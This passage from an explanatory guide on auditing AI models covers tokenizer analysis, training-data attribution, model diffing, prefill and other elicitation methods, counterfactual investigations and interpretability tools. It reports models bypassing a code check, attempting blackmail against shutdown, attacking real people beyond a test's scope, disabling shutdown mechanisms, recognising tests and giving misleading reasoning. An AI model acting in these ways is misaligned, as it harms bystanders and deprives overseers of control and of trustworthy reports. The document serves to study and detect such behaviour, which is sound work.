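That kind of check needs a known dataset to compare against. An auditor without one can still learn something from the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Developers commonly build a tokenizer by starting with single characters and repeatedly joining the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. The finished tokenizer keeps these merges in order, so it contains a ranking of the most common pairs in the text it was built on. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Data Mixture Inference* how to infer from this ranking the mix of languages and kinds of text in that text.

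Here is a toy version with only English and German. The figures are invented and show how often each pair occurs per 1,000 neighbouring pairs.

| Pair | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| t + h | 30 | 2 |
| c + h | 5 | 25 |
| e + i | 2 | 20 |
| n + g | 10 | 8 |

Let $p$ be the share of English. The tokenizer's list has "th" before "ch", so "th" must have been more frequent in the mixture:

$30p + 2(1-p) > 5p + 25(1-p)$

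This gives $p > 0.48$. Further down, "ei" comes before "ng", which means that

$2p + 20(1-p) > 10p + 8(1-p)$

and so $p < 0.6$. Two comparisons have put the share of English between 48 and 60 per cent. A real tokenizer has tens of thousands of merges, each of which adds more comparisons like these. The auditor recounts the pairs after every merge and has a program find the mixture that violates the fewest comparisons by the least. The sample texts have to resemble the developer's, and the method can't detect a language that the auditor didn't think to include.

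A tokenizer's merges reflect the text it was trained on, which may differ a good deal from the model's training data. For example, Hayase and colleagues estimated that about 60 per cent of the text used to train GPT-3.5's tokenizer was computer code, but the share in the model's training data may be different. A developer usually builds the tokenizer before training the model, often from a sample of the data, and can change the mix afterwards. Fine-tuning normally doesn't change the merges, so they don't reflect the fine-tuning data. A developer can also reuse somebody else's tokenizer. Meta built Llama 3's by extending one of OpenAI's, so most of its merges reflect OpenAI's choice of text. Even so, if a developer's dataset description lists no Russian but the tokenizer has many long Russian tokens, the auditor has good reason to ask the developer why.

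### Tracing a behaviour to training examples

If the training data survives, the auditor can try to find the examples responsible for a particular behaviour. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* does this for an unplanted fault in the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 2. The model refused harmful requests after supervised fine-tuning. After preference tuning, it still refused them on their own but often complied if they came with a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit.

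The method describes both the change in behaviour and each training example as a difference between activations. Let $a(\cdot)$ be the average activations when the checkpoint from before preference tuning reads an answer. For 150 harmful requests, Goodfire subtracted the activations for the old refusal from those for the new, compliant answer, and averaged the results:

$b = \text{mean}\,[\,a(\text{new answer}) - a(\text{old answer})\,]$

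The two answers in each preference-tuning example give a difference of their own:

$d = a(\text{preferred}) - a(\text{rejected})$

Goodfire ranked all 378,000 examples by how closely $d$ points in the same direction as $b$. Some examples near the top seemed to have their labels swapped, because the preferred answer complied with a crude or harmful request and the rejected one refused.

A ranking like this shows only that some examples resemble the behaviour. Goodfire changed the data and repeated the preference tuning to find out whether those examples caused it.

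| Change to the data | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked examples | 63% |
| Swap their preferred and rejected answers | 78% |
| Remove the answers of the four worst of the 20 models that wrote the data | 84% |

The first change removed about 8 per cent of the data without hurting the model's scores on three standard tests, and the second slightly lowered its score in mathematics. This is good evidence that the examples had a causal effect as a group, though not that any single one did. METR has proposed the same kind of test for investigating serious incidents. Ranking the examples cost about $30, compared with $320 for a method based on gradients and $500 for asking a language model to rate every answer. Retraining costs extra and would be the main expense for a much larger model.

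Goodfire already knew which behaviour to look for. It also grouped ordinary prompts and training examples by similarity, to see whether a problem would show up without a targeted search. One group contained harmful requests that the model had started to answer, but Goodfire doesn't claim that this would have been enough to rediscover the link with formatting.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

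Often the fine-tuning data is missing but the auditor has the model from before and after. Model diffing compares the two to find what changed. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025), the two models read the same 10,000 pieces of web text, which have nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions $j$, the researchers averaged the difference between the activations in the middle layer:

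$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h^{\text{ft}}_j(x_i) - h^{\text{base}}_j(x_i)\right]$

Here $h^{\text{ft}}$ and $h^{\text{base}}$ are the activations of the fine-tuned and the original model on text $x_i$, and $N$ is 10,000. Averaging removes whatever depends on the particular text. If an activation had only two numbers and the differences on three texts were (0.9, −0.4), (1.1, 0.5) and (1.0, −0.1), the average would be (1.0, 0). Fine-tuning shifted the first number by about the same amount on each text, and the changes in the second cancel out.

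People can't readily interpret a list of numbers like this, so Minder and colleagues turned it into words in two ways. First, they inserted the average difference into the model in place of an ordinary activation and looked at which tokens it predicted. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, these included "stocks", "options" and "investments". They also added the difference to the activations while the model generated text. When they did this with a model trained to express a love of cats and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included "a cozy cat coffee".

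They then gave an investigator agent built on GPT-5 these results for 33 models with planted behaviours, such as false beliefs about baking. Another language model graded the agent's conclusions from 1 to 5.

| Agent | Broad aim identified (grade 2 or more) | Much of the detail identified (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, up to 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
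| Chat only, up to 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The agent was much better at naming the subject of the fine-tuning than at working out what the model had learned about it. Even so, the subject alone can be more than an auditor could learn from the training records. The cat-loving model, for example, was fine-tuned on lists of numbers, so an auditor who read the entire dataset would have found nothing about cats.

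Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every fine-tuning example is about baking, the model can lower its loss by making baking-related words more likely in any text, whatever the subject. They tested this by replacing the trace in the fine-tuned model's activations with the corresponding part of the original model's activations. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models they tried, and predictions on ordinary text improved in two of them.

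The explanation also shows when the method should fail. Adding one ordinary web document for every ten fine-tuning documents made the trace much weaker, and with equal amounts no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5. In one model, the false beliefs also grew weaker, so there was less to find. Broad training of the kind that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot left little or no trace. Commercial fine-tuning usually covers many subjects, so the 91 per cent figure probably doesn't apply to it. I doubt the method would have found the goblins in GPT-5.5, for example.

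Two newer methods look for the change elsewhere. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and keeps only the strongest pattern in the difference. Any matrix of differences $\Delta W$ is a sum of simple patterns, which a standard calculation sorts by size:

$\Delta W = \sum_k \sigma_k u_k v_k^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$

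Keeping only the first term, $\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top$, should isolate a planted behaviour if fine-tuning concentrated it there. On AuditBench, a set of models with planted behaviours that they are trained not to confess, this approach clearly beat earlier methods for models trained on synthetic documents but did little better than the baseline for models trained on transcripts.

The other method compares outputs. At each step, it exaggerates the difference between the scores that the fine-tuned model and a reference model give to possible next tokens. The generated text can then include a word that the fine-tuned model would almost never produce, if the reference model gives that word an even lower score. This worked about as well as the method based on weights. The paper calls it black-box, but it needs token scores, which many developers don't show to outsiders.

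Simpler approaches are sometimes just as good. Minder and colleagues' chat-only agents did very well on models that played a word-guessing game, because those models openly talked about the game. When Goodfire removed only a few examples, a language model that only rated how toxic each answer was chose them better than the activation method did. An auditor should probably try plain questions first, since they take little effort and need no second model.

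### Missing, merged and distilled models

Model diffing depends on having the right model to compare with, which a closed developer may never have released. An older related model can be enough. When Minder and colleagues compared their fine-tuned chatbots with the pretrained models from before any chat training, the agent did about as well, at least for five sets of false facts in two models. If that is also unavailable, the method that exaggerates differences in output can use a reference model with a safety prompt instead of the original. Still, it is much easier to ask for the earlier checkpoints when negotiating access, and a successor should make sure nobody deletes them to save space.

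A merged model has no single predecessor to compare it with. If an auditor subtracts one parent's weights, the result mixes the other parent's contribution with any later fine-tuning. An auditor who has both parents and can recover the proportions in which they were merged could rebuild the original merge and compare the model with it, though an error in the proportions would look like a change from training.

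Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, is harder to trace. If the new model starts from random weights, Zhu and colleagues' tests count it as independent of its teacher, which is correct by their definition. Bin Adil and Aamir call distillation invisible to any test of the weights. Developers can also distil into an existing model, as DeepSeek did when it trained several smaller public models on the outputs of its R1 model. *TokenPrint* placed the correct base model among its top two candidates for all five of the distilled models it tested. This indicates where the weights came from, but not which model's outputs were used in training. The best evidence for that is still a record of the training data or someone who remembers what was used.

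## Finding out what the model does and why

Knowing a model's ancestry and training data helps an auditor decide what to test. Some tests come straight from the claims ledger. Behaviours that nobody has recorded are harder to find because the auditor doesn't know what to ask about. For example, no sensible list of test questions would have included goblins before OpenAI's models began mentioning them.

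### Searching for unknown behaviours

Asking a model about its habits may not reveal them, because the model may be unable to report them or may deny them. The models in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), for example, don't admit to their planted behaviours when asked directly. To find such a behaviour, an auditor usually has to put the model in a situation that triggers it.

A person can't write enough test situations by hand, so auditors get other language models to do it. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, starts from a short description of a scenario. An AI investigator plays the user and invents whatever the target model would see, such as emails, files and the results of its commands, while the target responds over many turns. Anthropic uses Petri to explore simulated jobs in which a failure would plausibly do harm. Because the emails and commands are simulated,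 the auditor can safely let the model misbehave. The search still covers only the kinds of scenario that somebody thought of.

An auditor can also use the model outside the chat format. A chatbot's software turns each conversation into one long text, with markers that show where the user's and the model's turns begin. Fine-tuning mostly teaches the model what to write after the marker that opens its own turn. If the developer trained the model to hide something, that training probably had most of its effect there too. An auditor who controls the whole text can have the model write from some other point.

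Suppose the invented lender also has a chatbot, which its builders fine-tuned to steer customers from the south towards more expensive loans and to deny doing so. If the auditor asks about this, the chatbot starts with a denial, and the rest of its reply follows from that. The auditor can instead write the start of the reply, such as "For customers from the south, I recommend", so that a denial no longer fits, and let the model continue. Any model would finish that sentence somehow, so the auditor should also try the same opening with "north", and on the model from before fine-tuning if it is available, and compare how often the model recommends the more expensive loan in each case.

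The auditor can also have the model write the user's turn. Developers commonly leave users' messages out of the loss during fine-tuning, so training the model to issue denials would have had little direct effect on what it writes there. The model predicts what a user would say, and the result may resemble the conversations in its training data. If the simulated customers keep mentioning southern districts, the auditor has a reason to investigate those districts.

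A third option is to leave out the markers and give the model plain text to continue, as it did in pretraining, such as the first line of a staff memo about loan recommendations. If the builders planted the behaviour by training on documents that describe it, the model may reproduce some of the content of those documents, even though the policy would never appear in its replies to a customer.

The output of these techniques may be invented, so auditors should record it in the ledger as something to test. Anyone with the weights can use all three techniques, but many commercial services accept only ordinary user messages, so an external auditor should ask for control over the raw text when negotiating access.

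### How many tries are enough

If a behaviour appears in a share $p$ of replies, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent tries is $1 - (1 - p)^n$, the same formula as for random comprehension audits. For a behaviour that appears once in a thousand replies, the chance is only 26 per cent with 300 tries and reaches 95 per cent with about 3,000.

The formula also shows what an auditor can conclude from seeing nothing. If 300 tries produce no cases, the highest rate that would still leave a 5 per cent chance of this result satisfies

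$(1 - p)^{300} = 0.05$

which gives $p \approx 0.0099$. The auditor therefore has a 95 per cent upper bound of just under 1 per cent. (For larger samples, dividing 3 by the number of tries gives nearly the same answer.) For a widely used product, that bound is not very reassuring. At a million conversations a day, a rate of 1 per cent means 10,000 cases a day.

The bound also applies only to the kinds of situation in the sample. If all 300 questions to the lender's chatbot came from northerners, the bound doesn't apply to southerners. Even a random sample of real use may contain very few of the cases that matter. OpenAI's "Nerdy" personality accounted for most goblin mentions, but a random sample of 300 responses would have included seven or eight from it.

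For the same number of replies, an auditor who repeats prompts is more likely to miss a behaviour that few prompts trigger. Suppose one kind of prompt always triggers a behaviour, and 1 in 100 prompts is of that kind. An auditor who sends 300 different prompts once each has a 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour, while one who sends ten different prompts 30 times each has only a 10 per cent chance.

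The result can also depend heavily on how the auditor classifies the replies, usually with another language model. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same replies from fine-tuned models several times. The share that counted as misaligned varied from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent, depending on which model judged them and how the researchers treated borderline scores. More samples would not reduce that uncertainty, so the auditor has to read some of the replies and check the judge's decisions.

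### Mistake or misalignment

When an auditor finds a worrying behaviour, the remedy depends on its cause. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on model forensics, describes a hypothetical company that catches its model deleting the code that monitors it. If the model was confused, perhaps only trying to make the program faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them may be enough, but a model that meant to escape monitoring will probably find a way around the filter.

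The essay calls a bad action misalignment if the AI system knew the action violated the user's intent and took it anyway, and a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it. To tell the two apart, the investigators in *Model Incrimination*, the 2026 paper behind the essay, first read the model's chain of thought for hypotheses about why it acted as it did. They then test each hypothesis's predictions with counterfactual tests, in which they change one element of the situation and measure how the behaviour changes. Nobody knows the true cause, so they look for agreement between independent experiments.

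One of their cases concerns Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The investigators gave it a small programming task on an existing library. It had to set up an automatic check for type errors (places where code uses the wrong kind of data) and then save a change to the project's history. The check would run whenever someone saved such a change. The library already contained many type errors, so the check blocked the model's own change. Kimi could either fix all the errors or bypass the check, which would violate its instructions. It bypassed the check in 13 per cent of runs.

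The model's chain of thought often included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work", which suggested that it was lazy. If so, it should cheat less when there are fewer errors to fix. As the investigators reduced the number of errors, the workaround rate fell smoothly.

The investigators also tested whether Kimi had misunderstood the job. If it believed it should leave the errors alone, it should have said so at least sometimes when asked about the same situation in the third person. It never did, so they concluded that the shortcuts were intentional.

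The investigators next tried to find out whether Kimi knew that the developer would disapprove. If so, it might try to hide what it had done. They let it choose the scope of a review of its work, where a narrow review would miss the workaround and a broad one would catch it. A model with something to hide should choose the narrow review more often after cheating than after doing the job properly, but the investigators never saw this pattern.

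They interpreted that result cautiously, because Kimi might have recognised the test, failed to understand the choice, or disapproved of covering up even though it was willing to cheat. They concluded that the laziness was real, that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, and that they could easily be wrong.

Small numbers are another reason for caution with results like this. At a rate of 13 per cent, 100 runs produce about 13 workarounds. If an auditor saw no cover-up in those 13, the true rate of cover-ups could still be as high as 21 per cent. Running the same test on a model trained to hide its shortcuts would also help. If that model chose the broad review too, the test couldn't detect concealment.

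### Blackmail and whistleblowing

A counterfactual test can also change how people interpret a famous result. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes an experiment in which Claude controlled an email account at a fictional company. Claude read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the AI system down at 5 p.m. that day, then tried to blackmail the executive. Many readers took this as a sign that the model wanted to survive.

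The prompt in such tests included an instruction to analyse the situation and what it implied for the model's "ability to continue pursuing your goals". *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that when Hopman and colleagues removed this instruction, Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86 to 18 per cent. In a separate experiment, Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in the model's reasoning had a negligible effect on the rate.

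So the instruction caused most of the blackmail in that set-up. This doesn't quite rule out self-preservation, because the instruction may have worked by drawing the model's attention to its own shutdown. A blackmail rate of 18 per cent is also still high. But the finding is useful to a company deciding whether to give the model an email account, because it identifies a kind of sentence to keep out of prompts.

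The essay lists ten worrying behaviours that turned out to have less worrying explanations. In one, models solving maths problems disabled a shutdown mechanism despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda traced this to the models' confusion about which instruction took priority, and the behaviour disappeared when the prompt made the priority clear. Because the ten cases were chosen to show that benign explanations are common, an auditor can't use the list to estimate how often a new case will turn out to be benign.

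Often no single change is enough to establish why a model behaves as it does. Aditya and Gerson asked Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to improve a company's email asking investors for money. Among the company's files, the model found a legal review showing that the main client used the product to surveil ethnic minorities in Myanmar. In 65 per cent of runs, it added a warning to the email. When Aditya and Gerson replaced the legal review with mundane content, the rate fell to zero, so the surveillance material was clearly the trigger.

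It was less clear which features of the material mattered. Removing the ethical content reduced the rate to 35 per cent, a reduction about three times as large as that from any other single change. Removing several factors together reduced it to about 3 per cent. The recipient also made a large difference. The model gave warnings in 88 per cent of emails to the board, 23 per cent of those to a regulator and 11 per cent of those to landlords. A model concerned only about human rights would presumably have warned the regulator more often. Aditya and Gerson think the recipient's financial exposure also mattered.

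Factors can also interact. Changing Myanmar to Sweden had no effect at first, but reduced the rate from 18 to 13 per cent after the other changes. Aditya and Gerson call this drop notable in their summary and minimal in their detailed results. With 100 runs of each version, the standard error of the difference would be about 5 points, so an auditor would need many more runs to tell whether the country matters.

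### Counterfactual tests on a large scale

These investigations took people a lot of work. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a system developed at Anthropic and its fellowship programme that automates much of it. CHIVE first collects 30 responses from a target model to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly taken from real conversations between users and chatbots. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour. An investigator agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments to find the cause, each time editing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour occurs in new responses. Finally, a separate judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

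One user had asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a script with this line in it:

`return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;`

With `max` set to 10 and `min` to 2, the code picks a whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2, so it returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, for example as 2 to 9. The agent suspected that the variable names caused the error and changed them to `a` and `b`. The error then appeared in 1 of 30 responses. The names "upper" and "lower" also caused the error, but "multiplier" and "offset" did not.

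Because CHIVE starts from real conversations, it can find behaviours that nobody thought to test for. In one case, a model invented a file name because it had been instructed to reply with "NO other text". When that rule was removed, it pointed out that the file was missing. CHIVE has produced thousands of such explanations for about $1 to $2 each, and cheaper investigator models have run successful investigations for less than a tenth of that. An auditor needs only black-box access, meaning the ability to send the model prompts.

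Karvonen and colleagues rely on the measured effects rather than the written explanations, many of which they expect to be partly wrong or incomplete. To build a test set, they turned each experiment into a claim that a given edit changes the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out everything in between. The gap between these thresholds limits how many claims are mislabelled by chance, since the standard error of a difference can be as high as 13 points with 30 responses to each version. The researchers also filtered out edits that changed several things at once and behaviours that shifted for no apparent reason.

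The researchers then gave an AI agent a transcript and a claim, and asked it to predict whether the claim was true. Giving the agent any of three tools that read the target model's activations did not improve its predictions. This result is discouraging for such tools, but the test covered only claims that the agent could have settled by running the edit, had the rules allowed it. Auditors mainly want the tools for cases where no clean edit exists.

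An auditor might also ask the model what would have changed its answer. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour, and both improved a lot, to about the level of Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. But they found no sign that a model can predict its own behaviour better than others can. When they trained two small models on data about each other, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. An auditor should therefore give a model's account of its own motives no more weight than an outsider's guess from the same evidence.

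Karvonen and colleagues point out that most of the behaviours CHIVE found were fairly simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in short stories. Rerunning a long piece of work by an agent is harder. The developer must have kept the transcript and a copy of the files as they were at the time. The agent may also have used websites that have since changed, in which case another language model can simulate the websites' responses.

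### Rerunning an incident

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) worked this way after an incident in July 2026. It was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 when the model attacked real people who had nothing to do with the test. The model submitted malicious code to an open-source project, created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants. In its reasoning, it called its targets "personas", as if they were part of the exercise.

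That suggested Mythos 5 attacked because it wrongly thought the maintainer was simulated, which would be a fairly benign explanation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. When a transcript grows too long, agents like Mythos 5 summarise their work so far and continue from the summary. The AISI team recreated the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model continue, with simulated websites, or asked it about the maintainer.

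After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. If a false belief had caused the attack, correcting what the model said about the maintainer should have made it attack less.

The team then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 31 per cent. But the heading clearly had a large effect, so in this set-up an order influenced the model far more than facts about who would get hurt.

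Järviniemi and colleagues also studied the model's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. For example, Mythos 5 noticed a file of instructions for AI coding assistants in the project and concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. The team listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument. Every one they observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would permit the attack. Mythos 5 used such arguments more than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. The team thinks this was a form of motivated reasoning, probably in favour of finishing the task.

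To find out how widespread the behaviour was, AISI ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. It measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and read the chains of thought of the models that didn't.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
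| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two rows show why an auditor needs to know the causes of a model's behavior as well as its frequency. Neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-5.5 delivered any malicious code, but GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be difficult. It might well attack if doing so were easier, and no upper bound on the attack rate from these runs would cover that case.

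### Several motives, and edits that change too much

Most behaviour fits more than one motive. Gupta and colleagues point out that a model may seem to be pursuing a goal of its own when it is actually following an ambiguous instruction, playing a role, or applying a habit from training such as "finish the task". An auditor can look for a prediction on which these explanations differ. For instance, if Kimi had simply misread its instructions, its workaround rate would not obviously fall with the number of errors. A single successful prediction rarely settles the matter, so *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recommends combining several pieces of evidence with different weaknesses.

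Counterfactual tests also have weaknesses. An edit may remove only part of what the auditor intended. For example, deleting a paragraph about ethics may leave hints of the same concern in the other files. An edit can also change something else by accident. Removing any mention of human rights from a prompt also shortens it and makes the remaining legal risks more prominent.

To narrow down why a change has an effect, auditors usually make the same change in several ways. Gemma made fewer errors with the names `a` and `b`, which might have been because single letters are unusual or short. But the longer neutral names had the same effect, and "upper" and "lower" did not, so that explanation is much less likely. Auditors can also change factors in combination, as Aditya and Gerson did, though even ten factors with two settings each give 1,024 combinations.

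If an edit has no effect, the auditor should first suspect the edit. The essay advises changing one's mind very little after a failed prediction, unless there is strong reason to think the test would have detected the effect. This is sensible, but an investigator who discounts every failed prediction can hold on to a favourite explanation indefinitely. It seems fairer to write down in the ledger, before running a test, what result would count against the explanation.

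### Models that recognise tests

All of this assumes that a model behaves in tests as it does in ordinary use. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4 was far more likely to blackmail when it stated in its reasoning that the situation was real. *From 8B to Frontier*, a study of 22 models from nine developers, found that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models have largely stopped such behaviour in the blackmail test and two similar ones. These models may have improved or learned to recognise famous tests.

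AISI has the same problem with its hacking exercises. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs. Anthropic's later models attacked much less but suspected a test much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement is real. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 per cent of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated. Its 32 per cent rate may therefore be weak evidence of how it would behave on the real internet.

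Aditya and Gerson distinguish two kinds of awareness. A model may notice that a situation is artificial without knowing what the test is for, or work out what the test measures and adjust its behaviour. The second is more damaging because the model can then choose the answer that will look good. Kimi K2.5 added warnings to the email about as often when it mentioned that it might be in a test as when it didn't. That is mildly reassuring, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

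A test can also make a model look worse than it is, rather than better. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, Lindner and colleagues found Gemini models that recognised a test for a particular bad action and took the action on purpose.

More realistic tests help to some extent. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes a simulation, built on Petri, of a coding assistant working inside an AI company. AISI took tasks that its own staff had given to Claude and ran them through the simulation. The three Claude models it tested couldn't reliably tell the results from the real sessions. But when asked, they could reliably tell the alignment tests from ordinary work, apparently because the tasks themselves were recognisable. AISI saw no attempts to sabotage safety research, though it notes that a sophisticated model might try this only when confident of success.

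An auditor should probably not dismiss bad behaviour just because the model thought it was in a simulation. Mythos 5 claimed its targets were simulated, but they were real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. For good behaviour, records of real use are better evidence than tests, if the developer will share them.

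### Reasoning that misleads

Forensic work relies heavily on the chain of thought, which may be incomplete or false. One cause for concern is that training accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic let graders see the reasoning. Another is that models may give reasons that have little to do with their actions. Kimi K2.5 endorsed many motives at once when it explained its warnings, and it didn't cite ethics most often even though ethics had the largest measured effect. In the AISI reruns, models explicitly considered possible harm in only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model.

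The reasoning can still reveal more than the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave reasoning models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards one option. In one case, the hint came from "unauthorized access to the answer key database", but the model's answer referred only to "the given information". In another, a model's answer supported the hinted option with an invented medical mechanism that did not appear in its reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B planned in its reasoning what to leave out of the answer. An auditor who saw only the answers would have missed all this. Some developers show outsiders only a summary of the reasoning, so access to the full text is worth negotiating for. AISI had this access for every model in its investigation.

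*Model Incrimination* deals with unreliable reasoning by using it only to suggest hypotheses. If Kimi's remark about "a lot of work" had not reflected a real motive, reducing the work would probably have made no difference. Testing these hypotheses protects the auditor from false leads, but a motive goes untested if the model never mentions it and no investigator thinks of it. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily verify what the models wrote, but say they could not have understood the incident at all without it.

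For the same reason, *If we had a misalignment warning shot* disagrees with people who would accept unreadable reasoning as long as a monitor can still detect bad behaviour from it. Even if the monitor answered every yes-or-no question correctly, the auditor would still have to think of the right questions.

### Whether models have motives at all

Some researchers object to words like "lazy" and "motivated" altogether. Gupta and colleagues cite Summerfield and others, who compare research on AI scheming to 1970s attempts to teach apes language, arguing that both fields attributed too many human traits to their subjects, relied on anecdotes and used mental language without justification. Gupta and colleagues don't reject such language, but note that there is no agreed formal definition of intention, which concepts such as deception depend on. They want the evidence to match the claim. An auditor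 can say that a model disabled its shutdown mechanism based only on a record of its behaviour, but must rule out simpler explanations before calling this self-preservation.

Some evidence suggests that models don't weigh consequences as a person with a plan would. *Propensity Inference* (2026) varied how effective a forbidden action would be and found only small effects on how often models took it, although a schemer should care a good deal about whether a scheme will work. The paper treats this as some evidence that models respond more to whatever stands out in the story. It adds that its descriptions of effectiveness may have been too subtle, and that models may not have beliefs about effectiveness at all.

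*If we had a misalignment warning shot* concedes much of this. A model might hold a belief at one point in a text and not at another, or one part of it might drive an action while another part represents disapproval of it. The essay therefore defines a motivation as a simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many contexts. In this sense, calling Kimi lazy means it will tend to take shortcuts on long jobs. An auditor can check this on other jobs without settling whether Kimi minds hard work. If "lazy" doesn't help predict Kimi's behaviour on those jobs, the auditor should drop the word.

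This definition works less well for the distinction between misalignment and mistakes, which depends on what the system knew. When AISI asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer, it answered that an attack would harm a real person, then carried on with its task and attacked. One could say that it knew and didn't care, or that whatever produced the answer played no part in the action. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They couldn't test this because they lacked detailed information about how Anthropic had trained the model.

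## Reading the model's internal activity

A model's answers and chain of thought may leave out the real reason for its behaviour, but any information that affects the output has to pass through the activations. An auditor with the weights can record the activations for any input without knowing anything about the model's training. Interpreting them is much harder, because a large language model computes thousands of numbers for every token at each of its dozens of layers, and nobody assigned a meaning to any of them.

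### Turning activations into words

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tried several ways of reading these numbers on models with planted secrets. One of the models, a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B, plays a guessing game in which it gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) had introduced the game a few months earlier. The secret word never appeared in the training data, so the model had to infer it from examples of hints.

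The simplest tool is the logit lens. In its last step, a language model multiplies the final activations by a matrix $W_U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies this step early, to the activations $h_\ell$ from a middle layer $\ell$:

$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\right)$

Here "norm" rescales the activations as the model would, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The tool needs no training and outputs a ranked list of tokens.

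Cywiński and colleagues applied it to the "gold" model at the marker that opens the model's reply, before the model had written a hint. Of the top ten tokens, six were forms of "gold" or "golden" and four were forms of "sorry". The top hundred included translations of "gold" into many languages, related words such as "jewelry", and more apologies. An auditor who knew nothing about the game would have had a good lead. But a list of single tokens can't easily express a policy, such as the one in which the invented lender's chatbot steers southern customers towards expensive loans.

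### Probes and sparse autoencoders

An auditor with a specific yes-or-no question can train a linear probe, a small formula that estimates the answer from the activations:

$P(\text{yes} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$

The function $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. The auditor collects inputs whose answers they know, and a program adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until the formula fits those answers.

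Suppose the lender's chatbot had only two activations per message, and training a probe for "this customer lives in the south" gave $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -2.5$. A message with activations (2.9, 0.8) scores $2 \times 2.9 - 0.8 - 2.5 = 2.5$, which $\sigma$ converts to a probability of 92 per cent. A message with activations (1.2, 2.1) scores −2.2, which converts to 10 per cent.

Probes take little compute to train and run, but they detect only what the auditor thought to look for. They may also learn to detect something that merely correlates with the answer in the training examples, which could be why Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie.

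A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a question in advance. It rewrites the activations as a combination of a few "features" from a list of many thousands. An encoder calculates how active each feature is, and a decoder tries to rebuild the original activations from those numbers:

$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most features can be completely inactive. In the classic version, training minimises

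$L = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises total feature activity, with $\lambda$ setting the size of the penalty. (The training also fixes the length of each feature's direction in the decoder, since otherwise it could avoid the penalty by making the features tiny and the decoder's numbers huge.)

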